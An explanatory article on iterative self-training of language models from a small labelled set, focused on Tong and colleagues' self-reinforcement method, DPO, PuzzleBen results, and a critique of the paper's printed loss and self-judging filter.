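# Iterative self-training of language models from a small labelled set

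## What is iterative self-training from a small labelled set?

Iterative self-training is a family of methods that improve a language model by training it largely on text it produced itself. Developers first train the model on a small set of questions that people have answered, then have it answer a much larger set for which they have no answers. A filter selects some of these answers, the developers train the model on them, and the improved model generates answers again. Each pass of generating, filtering and training is called a round.

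Iterative self-training is attractive mostly because it reduces cost. Language models tend to do better on mathematics and puzzles when they write out their reasoning, called a rationale, before the answer, and the direct way to teach this is to train them on many worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, describe hand-made collections of rationales as expensive and think it infeasible to build one for every interesting problem, though they give no cost figure. Questions without solutions are much easier to find. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision*, add that the demand for annotated questions keeps growing as models get larger. Their method, self-reinforcement, starts from 6,400 questions with human rationales and uses another 6,400 without answers in each round. The starting set is small only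 by comparison, at a little over a quarter of the 22,528 annotated training questions in the dataset they collected.

The unlabelled questions have no reference answers, so nobody can look up whether the model's answers are right, and training on mistakes can entrench them. Methods in this family differ largely in how they select outputs to treat as reliable and what they do with the rest.

### The loop and its vocabulary

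A base model is a pretrained language model before any fine-tuning for the task: it has processed a great deal of text, but nobody has yet adjusted it to solve, say, riddles. The seed set is the small set of questions with human answers or rationales from which the loop starts. The ordinary way to use such a set is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

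$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a question, y the response in the training set, θ the model's adjustable parameters and 𝔼 an average over the examples. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and p_θ(y | x) is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of y. SFT makes the responses in the training set more probable, whether they are right or wrong.

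In Tong and colleagues' version, developers first fine-tune a base model on the seed set. The fine-tuned model (the stronger) and the original base model (the weaker) then answer the same unlabelled questions. Developers prompt the fine-tuned model to choose the better of the two answers to each question, and keep only the pairs in which it chooses its own. Training on those pairs makes the fine-tuned model's answers more probable and the base model's answers less probable. In the next round, the newly trained model becomes the stronger model, and the previous round's stronger model becomes the weaker one.

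A pseudo-label is a model's answer that is treated as correct during training. The idea is older than today's language models. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work in which a classifier labels new data and then trains on its own labels. Self-filtering means using the model's own judgement, or agreement among its answers, to choose which outputs to train on.

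The simplest agreement test is the majority vote, which samples several answers to one question and takes the most frequent as the pseudo-label. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used the vote to improve a trained model's answers, with 40 samples per question, and Huang and colleagues used it to create training data. In their example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, and tips 20% of the total. Two of three sampled solutions reach a total of $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96. The pseudo-label is therefore $108, and both rationales that led to it become training data. The majority answer can be wrong, but in their data wrong majority answers tended to have fewer samples behind them.

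A preference pair is two answers to the same question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Marking an answer as chosen implies less than using it as a pseudo-label, because the chosen answer can be better than the rejected one even when both are wrong.

An outside check makes most of this guesswork unnecessary. A verifiable reward is a training reward based on such a check, for instance a known answer or a program test. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one group trained its open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verification function replaces a learned model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the usual form, in which the verifier takes the question and the response and returns 1 or 0. The approach needs reliable checks and good annotations to begin with, as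 *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) points out, and a riddle whose answer is a free-text explanation has neither.

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k is. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

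$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of all k-sized draws that contain no correct answer. For 200 samples with 50 correct, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.25 for pass@1 and about 0.94 for pass@10. (The formula gives nearly 0.95. The shortcut 1 − 0.75¹⁰ gives the lower figure, but according to the 2021 paper it consistently underestimates pass@k.) The gap between the two measures matters for self-training because a model with those scores on a problem can already solve it, but not reliably, so training could raise pass@1 a lot without adding any new ability.

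### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for training on preference pairs that Tong and colleagues build on. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Before DPO, developers typically fitted a reward model to human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can spoil the training that follows.

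The derivation is short. The older objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, has a known best solution: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around gives the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the answer, plus a term that depends on the question alone. Now, the usual statistical model of preferences (Bradley–Terry) makes the chance of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The question-only term cancels in that difference. What remains is a loss made of nothing but the probabilities that two language models give to two answers:

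$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbols are these:

- x is the question, y_w the chosen ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected ("losing") one; D is the collection of preference pairs, over which 𝔼 takes the average.
- π_θ is the model in training.
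- π_ref is the reference model, which stays fixed. It is normally a copy of the SFT model from which the training started.
- ρ(y) is the log-ratio of an answer y. It measures how far training has moved the probability of that answer: zero for no change, positive if the answer has become more probable than under the reference model, negative if less.
- β is a positive number that scales the log-ratios. In the objective behind the loss, a larger β means a heavier penalty for drift.
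- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose β is 0.1, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The margin, which is the expression inside σ, is therefore also 0, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47.

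Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight the more badly the model orders the pair. The weight starts at β × 0.5, falls to about β × 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and keeps shrinking as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could ruin the model's output.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, although the chosen answer would then be less probable than it was before training. In addition, no term in the loss measures whether the chosen answer is correct. Whoever marks the pair decides that beforehand, and in a self-training loop the model does the marking. Tong and colleagues cite DPO for their training step, but they expand the initials as "Differential Performance Optimization", and their printed ranking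 loss differs from the formula above.

### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

Papers on these loops often call them "weak-to-strong", and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI project, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The setup is an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that the large model already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining, so the small model's labels only need to bring it out. The large models did regularly outperform their supervisors. Later theoretical work, such as *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the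 main limits to the quality of the weak model and the choice of training objective.

In the other sense of "weak-to-strong", a model learns from the difference between itself and a weaker version of itself. Chen and colleagues distinguish their method, which uses one model, from that of Burns and colleagues, which needs a weak supervisor and a separate strong model. Self-reinforcement also needs only one model, and Tong and colleagues used LLaMA2-13b throughout. In the first round, the stronger model is LLaMA2-13b after fine-tuning, and the weaker is the same network before fine-tuning. Self-reinforcement is therefore weak-to-strong only in this second sense, although Tong and colleagues present it as following the trend that Burns and colleagues began.

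The two designs also use the weak model's outputs in opposite ways. Burns and colleagues train the large model to reproduce them, while self-reinforcement uses them as the rejected half of each pair and trains the model away from them.

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, use the term more strictly, reserving it for cases in which the strong model gets neither true answers nor help from a superior model. They class a paper cited as "Tong et al. (2024)", probably the self-reinforcement paper, as semi-supervised learning because it relies on a small set of standard answers. (Their one-line description of it, learning from differences between a model's responses and experts' responses, better fits the method of Chen and colleagues.) "Semi-supervised" seems the more accurate label, but the distinction depends partly on where one counts the human labels. In the mathematics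 experiments, Yang and colleagues first train their weak models on true solutions, so human labels still enter through the weak model.

### How much human supervision each method needs

STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), published by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, is the earliest of the closely related methods. They had large sets of questions with known final answers, but only about ten worked examples with rationales. They put these examples before each question, had the model write a rationale and an answer, and kept the rationale only if the answer was correct. They then fine-tuned on the kept rationales, generated new ones with the resulting model, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original pretrained model to limit overfitting. The filter amounts to what is now called a verifiable reward, and they showed that the procedure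 approximates a reinforcement learning objective with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

A self-training loop that trains only on correct solutions stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts contribute nothing to training. One remedy, called "rationalization", is to show the model the correct answer as a hint, have it write a rationale that leads to that answer, and remove the hint before training. The model then trains on the rationale as if it had written it without help.

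They tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, prompting with worked examples gave 36.6% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the bare answers gave 60.0%, the plain loop 68.8% and the loop with rationalization 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times larger. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was far lower: 3.1% from prompting, 5.8% from bare answers, 10.1% from the plain loop and 10.7% with rationalization. GPT-J is long outdated, so only the comparisons between training methods are still useful.

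Checking only the final answer lets some faulty reasoning into the training set. A blind guess on a five-way question is right a fifth of the time, and the filter then keeps whatever reasoning came with it. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to enlarge the training set, they got more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and the final models were weaker. The starting model must also be able to do some of the task already, and GPT-2 was too weak to start the process even on addition. STaR is still the main iterative baseline in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that its gains in accuracy often come with a large loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

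Zelikman and colleagues also suggested replacing the answer key with a majority vote over many samples. Later in 2022, Huang and colleagues trained on majority-vote answers and needed no labels for the training questions, only a few human-written rationales in the prompt. SPIN, the self-play method that Chen and colleagues published in January 2024, trains on pairs of answers. In every round, the human answer is the chosen one and the previous model's answer is the rejected one. The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues, from the same month, start from a seed set. The model then scores several of its own answers to each new question, and the best and worst form a pair. Self-reinforcement followed in May 2024.

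| Method | Correct answers to the questions in the loop | Other human material | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Final answers, every round | About 10 example rationales | SFT |
| Self-consistency training | None | A few example rationales | SFT |
| SPIN | Full responses to 50,000 prompts, every round | None | Preference loss close to DPO |
| Self-rewarding models | None | 3,200 responses and 1,630 examples of grading | SFT on the seed set, then DPO |
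| Self-reinforcement | None | 6,400 questions with rationales | SFT on the seed set, then DPO, by its authors' description |

Self-reinforcement is most similar to self-rewarding models. Both start with human labels and then rely on the model's own judgement, but they build preference pairs differently. Yuan and colleagues draw all the candidate answers from one model and choose between them by score alone. Tong and colleagues draw the two answers from two versions of the model and assume, before any filtering, that the fine-tuned version will usually write the better rationale.

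## How does one round work, and what did it achieve?

Tong and colleagues number their models in order of training. π₀ is the base model, π₁ is that model after SFT on the seed set, and π₂ and π₃ come from the first and second rounds of preference training. They state the method's main assumption in two ways. In their overview, they assume that the fine-tuned model does better than the base model on some questions of the kind it trained on. In the third step, they assume without qualification that it writes better rationales. The weaker version is much easier to believe, and it also explains why a round needs a filter to pick out the questions on which π₁ is better.

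### The questions

Most reasoning datasets have answers or rationales for every question, so Tong and colleagues built PuzzleBen, which includes unlabelled questions. It has five kinds of question, split into 22,528 annotated training questions, 10,000 unannotated ones and 2,618 test questions. The annotated training questions and the test questions add up to 25,146, one fewer than the total they state.

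| Kind | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brainteasers | Solve a problem that takes some lateral thinking | Braingle, a puzzle website |
| Riddles | See through wordplay or a misleading description | ahaPuzzles, another puzzle website |
| Puzzles | Deduce an answer step by step | sawaal, a question-and-answer website |
| Parajumbles | Put shuffled sentences back in order | Two admission and language tests, and shuffled news paragraphs |
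| Critical reasoning | Find the assumption, paradox or conclusion in a short argument | Questions in the style of the GRE and GMAT, two tests for graduate study |

Users of the websites have reviewed the answers, which helps but doesn't guarantee a clean set. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) also scraped Braingle, taking the 250 hardest mathematics problems and the 250 hardest logic problems, and a read-through removed 22 of the 500 for poor or ambiguous wording. The hardest problems may be worse worded than average, so this 4% is not an estimate for PuzzleBen, but it shows that some bad questions get past a site's users. For the seed set, Tong and colleagues describe an extra check in which people discussed any question that seemed uncertain and voted on the answer.

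The average rationale in PuzzleBen is 396 characters long, slightly longer than the average question. At that length, the 6,400 rationales in the seed set total about 2.5 million characters of human explanation. That is a lot of text for a method that Tong and colleagues present as needing minimal human supervision, although much of it already existed on puzzle sites.

All the experiments used LLaMA2-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Training used QLoRA, which saves memory by keeping the model's own weights frozen in compressed form and training only small matrices added to them.

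Two rounds of 6,400 unlabelled questions need 12,800 in total, but PuzzleBen has only 10,000 without annotations. Either the second round reused at least 2,800 questions from the first, or some questions came from the annotated set with their answers hidden. The annotated set could have supplied them, since 16,128 of its questions were not in the seed set. The model got the same amount of human help either way. But if questions were reused, the model had a second chance at them, and its second-round gains are weaker evidence that the loop can keep going than gains on new questions would be.

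### One riddle through one round

One of PuzzleBen's sample riddles is "What has 13 hearts, but no other organs?" The answer is a deck of cards, because the suit of hearts has 13 cards. Suppose this riddle is in the unlabelled batch, with its answer and rationale hidden. The model outputs below are invented for illustration.

By this point, the developers have already produced π₁ by running SFT on the base model with the seed set. Tong and colleagues describe this step as increasing the joint probability of the rationale and the answer, but the sum in their printed loss stops at the last token of the rationale, so taken literally it leaves out the final answer. More likely, the rationale and answer form one string and the notation is imprecise.

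Both models now receive the riddle. The base model continues the text, so it might write that an octopus has three hearts and that 13 is more than three, then start another riddle about something with a neck and no head. The fine-tuned model has been trained on thousands of examples that give a question, then an explanation, then an answer. It might write that "hearts" can also mean a suit of cards, that a deck has 13 of them, and that the answer is a deck of cards.

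Next, the developers put both responses into a prompt and have π₁ compare them for relevance, coherence and detail in the rationale. If π₁ picks its own response, they add the question, both rationales and both answers to the round's training set, with π₁'s text as the chosen half and text from the base model, π₀, as the rejected half. If π₁ picks π₀'s response, they discard the pair. Keeping such pairs with the roles reversed could let π₁ learn from the cases in which fine-tuning had made it worse, but the method doesn't do this.

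The example with the octopus and the deck of cards goes well, but others might not. Suppose π₁ had answered "a box of Valentine chocolates, because those hearts are shapes". That is wrong, but it recognises the double meaning of "hearts" and reads better than the octopus response, so the pair would probably be kept. Training would then make a wrong answer more probable, along with a useful first step. It would be worse if the base model answered "a deck of cards" without explanation while π₁ gave a long, tidy argument for the chocolates. Because the criteria favour detail, π₁ could well rate its own response higher, and training would then make the correct answer less probable.

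In the last step, the developers train π₁ on the surviving pairs by DPO to get π₂. The loss applies to each response as a whole, so it does not single out the sentence about the card suit. Training reinforces whatever π₁'s responses regularly do that π₀'s do not, whether that is seeing a pun, staying on the question, or ending with a clearly stated answer. A base model and its fine-tuned version differ a great deal in the last two, which matters when interpreting the scores.

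As the chosen half, π₁'s own text has one advantage over human text because it is probable under π₁ almost by definition. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a single training step on one answer improves a model's accuracy. To a first approximation, the gain grows with the probability the model already assigns to that answer, because a step on a very improbable answer has little effect on what the model normally writes. However, the calculation also multiplies that probability by a reward for being correct, and in self-reinforcement nobody checks correctness.

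The second round repeats the procedure with both models moved up one place. Tong and colleagues write the general rule as

$$\pi_t = \text{DPO}(\pi_{t-1},\, \pi_{t-2})$$

so π₃ comes from comparing π₂ with π₁, and the base model has left the loop. For the riddle, both responses might now mention playing cards, and the pair would differ only in how clearly they explain the answer. Or π₁ might still choose the chocolates on a second sampling while π₂ gets it right.

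π₁'s style of answer is the chosen one in the first round and the rejected one in the second, so if the same riddle came up in both batches, training could raise the probability of a response and then lower it. This is harmless if π₂ has improved on π₁, but otherwise the second round teaches the model to move away from a good answer.

*Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar loop with a firmer check. The model also starts with SFT on a labelled set and then goes through DPO, with both responses in each preference pair coming from the same model. It then writes solutions to the training questions, and a solution enters the labelled set only if its final answer matches the known one. The developers then train the original base model on the enlarged set and repeat the process. Checking answers and restarting from the base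 model both help keep mistakes from carrying over between rounds. Self-reinforcement does neither, because each model continues from the last one and the only check is the model's evaluation of its own work.

### The scores

Tong and colleagues report these accuracies on PuzzleBen's test questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Difference from SFT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (π₀) | 10.38% | −6.95 |
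| SFT on the seed set (π₁) | 17.33% | – |
| ReFT | 22.47% | +5.14 |
| Self-reinforcement, round one (π₂) | 28.11% | +10.78 |
| Self-reinforcement, round two (π₃) | 37.82% | +20.49 |

Two rounds of self-training, with no new human answers, more than doubled the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The second round added 9.71 points, nearly as much as the first, and each round added more than fine-tuning on the seed set had.

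The differences are too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test questions. With 2,618 questions, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point or less, and the gap between the two rounds is more than seven times the standard error of the difference. But chance also affects the seed set, which Tong and colleagues drew at random, and the sampled responses and order of training, which vary between runs. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a second attempt would end at 38% or at 30%.

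The test questions in the table are multiple choice, so blind guessing would score 25% with four options and 20% with five. The base model scored 10.38%, about half of that, and the fine-tuned model is still below the guessing rate. Even a model that knew nothing would do better if it always picked an option, so many responses probably contained no answer that the scoring could recognise. This is what one would expect from a base model that drifts into another riddle.

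If that is right, part of the rise from 10% to 38% comes from learning to finish with a usable answer, which is useful but isn't better reasoning. Training π₁ away from π₀ should teach this very efficiently, because the rejected responses would be full of rambling and missing answers. The model must also have become better at choosing among the options, since round two's 37.82% is well above chance for four or five of them. Accuracy alone can't show how much each improvement contributed to the gain. Reporting the share of responses with a valid option for each model would help considerably.

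The comparison with ReFT also has problems. ReFT ("reinforced fine-tuning") starts with SFT as a warm-up, then samples several rationales from the model for each training question and applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *ReFT* (2024) counts a solution as correct when the answer extracted from it matches the known one, and tests the method on mathematics problems, where extracting a number is easy. An explanation of a riddle or the right order of five sentences is much harder to match automatically, so ReFT may be poorly suited to PuzzleBen. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as an advantage that ReFT needs no data beyond the SFT set, but in this comparison that is a handicap. If the ReFT baseline trained on the same 6,400 seed questions, self-reinforcement had seen twice as many questions after one round and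 up to three times as many after two.

Tong and colleagues also report a score of 36.04% for LLaMA2-13b after SFT on PuzzleBen, but they do not state how many annotated questions that model was trained on. It can hardly have been the same 6,400, since SFT on those gave 17.33%. The natural guess is all 22,528. If that is correct, self-reinforcement matched full supervision with 28% of the labels, which is the most impressive comparison in the paper. Self-reinforcement scored 1.78 points higher, but this lead is too small to count as a win because its standard error is about 1.3 points. Without the size of the training set, nobody can work out how many labels the method saves.

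Several of the percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 2,618 questions. 17.33% would be 453.7 correct answers, 22.47% would be 588.3 and 36.04% would be 943.5, and rounding the percentages to two decimals is too fine to explain the fractions. The scores may be averages over the five kinds of question, or the scoring may have covered a slightly different number of questions. Averaging over kinds would be sensible, though it would give a question of a rare kind more weight than one of a common kind.

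### The printed loss has the wrong sign

The formulas for the training step are a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because training with them as printed would not give the reported results. Tong and colleagues first assign a score to each model's output:

$$s_i = \beta \log \frac{P_{\pi_i}(r_i, y_i \mid x_i)}{P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r_i, y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here x_i is the question, and r_i and y_i are the rationale and the answer that the model π_i wrote. The score resembles the log-ratio in DPO, except that the model that wrote each answer scores it, while in DPO the model in training scores both answers. *Self-Explore* (2024), which applies DPO to mathematical reasoning, uses the usual form, with the same model π_θ in the numerator for the chosen and rejected answers.

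Tong and colleagues call π_ref the "reference base model", which most naturally means π₀. The base model's own answers then always score zero, since the numerator and denominator are the same. The answers of π₁ score, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[s_1] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_1(r, y \mid x)}{\pi_0(r, y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\ge\; 0$$

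KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. The score measures how far training has moved the model from π₀, not whether the model has improved. More capable models will obtain higher scores, as Tong and colleagues write, but so will any other model that differs from π₀. For example, if the base model were fine-tuned only on wrong answers, its outputs would still score above zero on average.

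The ranking loss comes next:

$$L = \sum_{i,j:\; s_i > s_j} \max(0,\; s_i - s_j)$$

The sum includes only pairs in which s_i is larger than s_j, so the difference is always positive and the maximum has no effect. For two answers, the loss is the distance between their scores, |s₁ − s₀|. Minimising this loss pulls the two scores together, whereas DPO pushes them apart.

The formula looks like a slip in copying an older one. *RRHF* (2023), a method for training on ranked responses, has the loss

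$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

where r is the reward for a response (not a rationale, as above) and p is its log-probability per token. The sum runs over pairs in which response i is worse than response j, so the loss is positive only if the model finds the worse response more probable. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) points out that it falls to zero as soon as the better response is ahead. The table compares the three losses for one pair. "Lead" means the score of the better answer minus that of the worse one, with each method's own kind of score.

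| Lead of the better answer | Loss as Tong and colleagues print it | RRHF ranking loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 |

Only the printed loss goes up as the better answer pulls ahead.

Swapping s_i and s_j inside the maximum would not fix the loss, because the sum would still cover only pairs with s_i > s_j. Every term would be max(0, a negative number), so the loss would always be zero. In RRHF, a separate reward ranks the responses, and the model is trained to make its probabilities follow that ranking. Tong and colleagues use the same scores to set the ranking and to measure the error, so the error is always zero. A working version would have to take the ranking from the filter, where π₁ has already marked one answer as better.

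Their formula for later rounds has the same trouble and a further one:

$$L_{\text{iter}} = \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ s_i^{t-1} > s_j^{t-2}}} \max\big(0,\; s_j^{t-1} - s_i^{t-2}\big)$$

The superscripts show which model wrote the answer. Minimising the loss lowers the newer model's scores relative to the older model's, which is again the wrong way round. The subscripts also swap places between the condition and the term. If they number the questions, then i ≠ j means that the loss never compares two answers to the same question, even though the whole idea of the method is to make that comparison.

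It is hard to see how the printed loss could have produced the reported gains. If the reference is the base model and each answer is scored as printed, minimising the loss draws π₁ back towards π₀, and accuracy should fall from 17% towards 10%. If the scores and the reference are instead those of ordinary DPO, with π₁ as both the starting point and the reference, every score begins at zero, the loss is already at its minimum, and training does nothing. But accuracy rose by more than ten points, so the code must have done something other than minimise this formula.

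The best guess is that Tong and colleagues used ordinary DPO. Their introduction gives the initials their usual meaning, "Direct Preference Optimization". The other expansion, "Differential Performance Optimization", appears only in their description of the method and has no citation. They may have run a standard DPO program and written the equations separately. Or they may have maximised the printed quantity, which would push the scores apart with the same force however wide the gap became. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without DPO's decreasing weights could ruin a model's output. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* gives a similar warning about RRHF's ranking loss, where a constant weight on lowering the worse answer's score can be too strong and harm the model.

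Even if the method was DPO, the choice of reference model remains open, and the same data and loss could give a large update or hardly any depending on that choice. With π₁ as the reference, both log-ratios start at zero and every pair starts with full weight. With π₀ as the reference, the first round of training starts from a model that already favours its own answers. If the log-ratios are +20 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one, which is plausible for a text of a hundred tokens or more, then with β at 0.1 the margin is 4 and the pair has less than 4% of the weight it would have at a margin of zero.

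Released code would resolve all of these questions. In their abstract, Tong and colleagues promise to publish the dataset and code soon, but the link is still a placeholder that reads "Anonymity Link". The preprint was submitted on 7 May 2024, and its listing shows no revisions. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, links to no model or dataset, and its entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only the preprint. No later version with corrected formulas seems to have appeared, so the method's outline is still better documented than its central step.

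### One model, one benchmark, two rounds

The missing details matter more because there do not seem to be any independent replications. Zhou and colleagues cite the paper in a list of related work but do not test the method. The evidence for self-reinforcement is thus a single sequence of runs on one model and one benchmark that the same team built. These runs show that the loop can work, since accuracy rose twice by a wide margin without new human answers, but they give little idea of how often it would work elsewhere.

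The choice of model could matter a great deal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several model families under scarce data, noisy rewards and self-generated rewards, and found that the results depended on the starting model. Its basic method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so its findings do not carry over directly to preference pairs. Still, if some models learn from weak supervision and others don't, a success with LLaMA2-13b alone could be partly due to the choice of that model. LLaMA2-13b was also fairly weak on this benchmark, which left a lot of room for easy improvement.

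*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) tested the DPO step more closely, using language models in place of unreliable human supervisors. These models supplied both the demonstrations for SFT and the comparisons between answers. SFT on the flawed demonstrations still helped somewhat, but several further rounds of DPO on the flawed comparisons brought little or no gain and sometimes made the trained models worse. DPO did improve the same models when the comparisons were perfectly reliable, so the problem was the flawed feedback. In the researchers' explanation, a strong penalty for drift keeps the model from changing enough to correct what it learned from bad demonstrations, while a weak one lets it learn the errors in the comparisons. Only a narrow range of penalties in between gave any improvement.

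This isn't a replication of self-reinforcement, so both results can be right. Tong and colleagues start from human rationales that people had checked, so π₁ has fewer errors to unlearn. Their comparisons also have a built-in advantage in the first round, because only one of the two models has been trained for the task. A judge that always picked π₁ would be right more often than not. That advantage is smaller in the second round, when both models have been trained, and it should keep shrinking if later models become more alike. One would therefore expect trouble in later rounds, after the experiment stops.

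Tong and colleagues leave open whether the method stays stable over many rounds, and two rounds are too few to tell. The second gain was almost as large as the first, so their results show no sign of a plateau yet, though they don't rule one out. At 9.71 points a round, accuracy would pass 100% in the seventh additional round, so the gains have to shrink by then.

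## What does each filter remove?

Almost all of the gain from self-reinforcement depends on its filter. SFT alone gave 17.33% accuracy, and self-reinforcement with the filter raised it to 28.11% after the first round and 37.82% after the second. Tong and colleagues also ran both rounds without the filter, training on every pair with the newer model's response as the chosen one. Accuracy was then 18.32% after the first round and 18.28% after the second. Both are about a point above SFT alone, a difference that could easily be luck on 2,618 questions.

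Without reference answers, a filter needs another signal that tends to go with correctness. The signal can be the model's comparison of two responses (as in self-reinforcement), agreement among several answers, or a measure of the model's confidence. Filters based on each signal let through a different kind of mistake.

### The model as judge of its own answers

The filtering prompt contains the question, the two responses and four criteria. A good response is relevant to the question, is "seemingly correct and coherent", has no repeated or nonsense words, and provides some rationale, explanation or answer. The model must then answer only "yes" or "no" to whether Response 1 is better than Response 2.

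Three of these criteria concern the text, not the solution. The other concerns only whether the solution appears correct. An explanation that never reaches an answer can still meet the last criterion. Tong and colleagues also describe the rule in two ways. In the main text, they keep a pair only if π₁'s response is better, but in a note below the prompt, they remove pairs in which it is "obviously worse", which would keep pairs where the two responses are close in quality.

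The accuracies of the two models suggest that the filter's effect came mostly from selecting for something other than correctness. If both models did as well on the unlabelled questions as on the test questions, and their successes were independent, both responses would be wrong on about 74% of questions and both right on about 2%. Only π₁ would be right on 16%, and only the base model on 9%. Removing every pair in which only the base model is right would therefore shrink the training set by just 9%, which alone seems unlikely to turn a gain of one point into a gain of eleven. In most pairs both answers would be wrong, so the judge could only choose between them by the quality of the text.

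The filter probably removed the rambling or unfinished responses that would explain why the fine-tuned model scored below the guessing rate. Without the filter, these responses enter training as chosen examples, whereas most of the filtered ones stay on the question and finish. Replacing the judge with a short program that rejects repetitive text and missing answers could test this explanation. If accuracy still rose to about 28%, the model's judgement would have added little.

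Tong and colleagues don't report what share of the pairs the filter kept, which affects how to interpret the ablation. If the filter removed a tenth of the pairs, that tenth must have cancelled almost everything the model could have learned from the rest, which seems unlikely. If it removed most of them, the size of the effect is easier to explain, but then π₁ usually failed to write the better response even by its own judgement, which would undermine the assumption behind the method. Each figure also comes from a single run, so part of the gap could be due to an unlucky run without the filter.

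### Order and self-preference

The stronger model's response always came first, and Tong and colleagues report no check with the order reversed. The order matters because language models often favour a response for its place in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 answered each question twice and a judge saw the two similar answers in both orders. Most judges favoured the first position.

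Newer judges can lean the other way, toward the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) includes counts of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in only one, and GPT-4o-mini chose the second in 273 of 329. It is therefore unclear which position a fine-tuned LLaMA2-13b favours.

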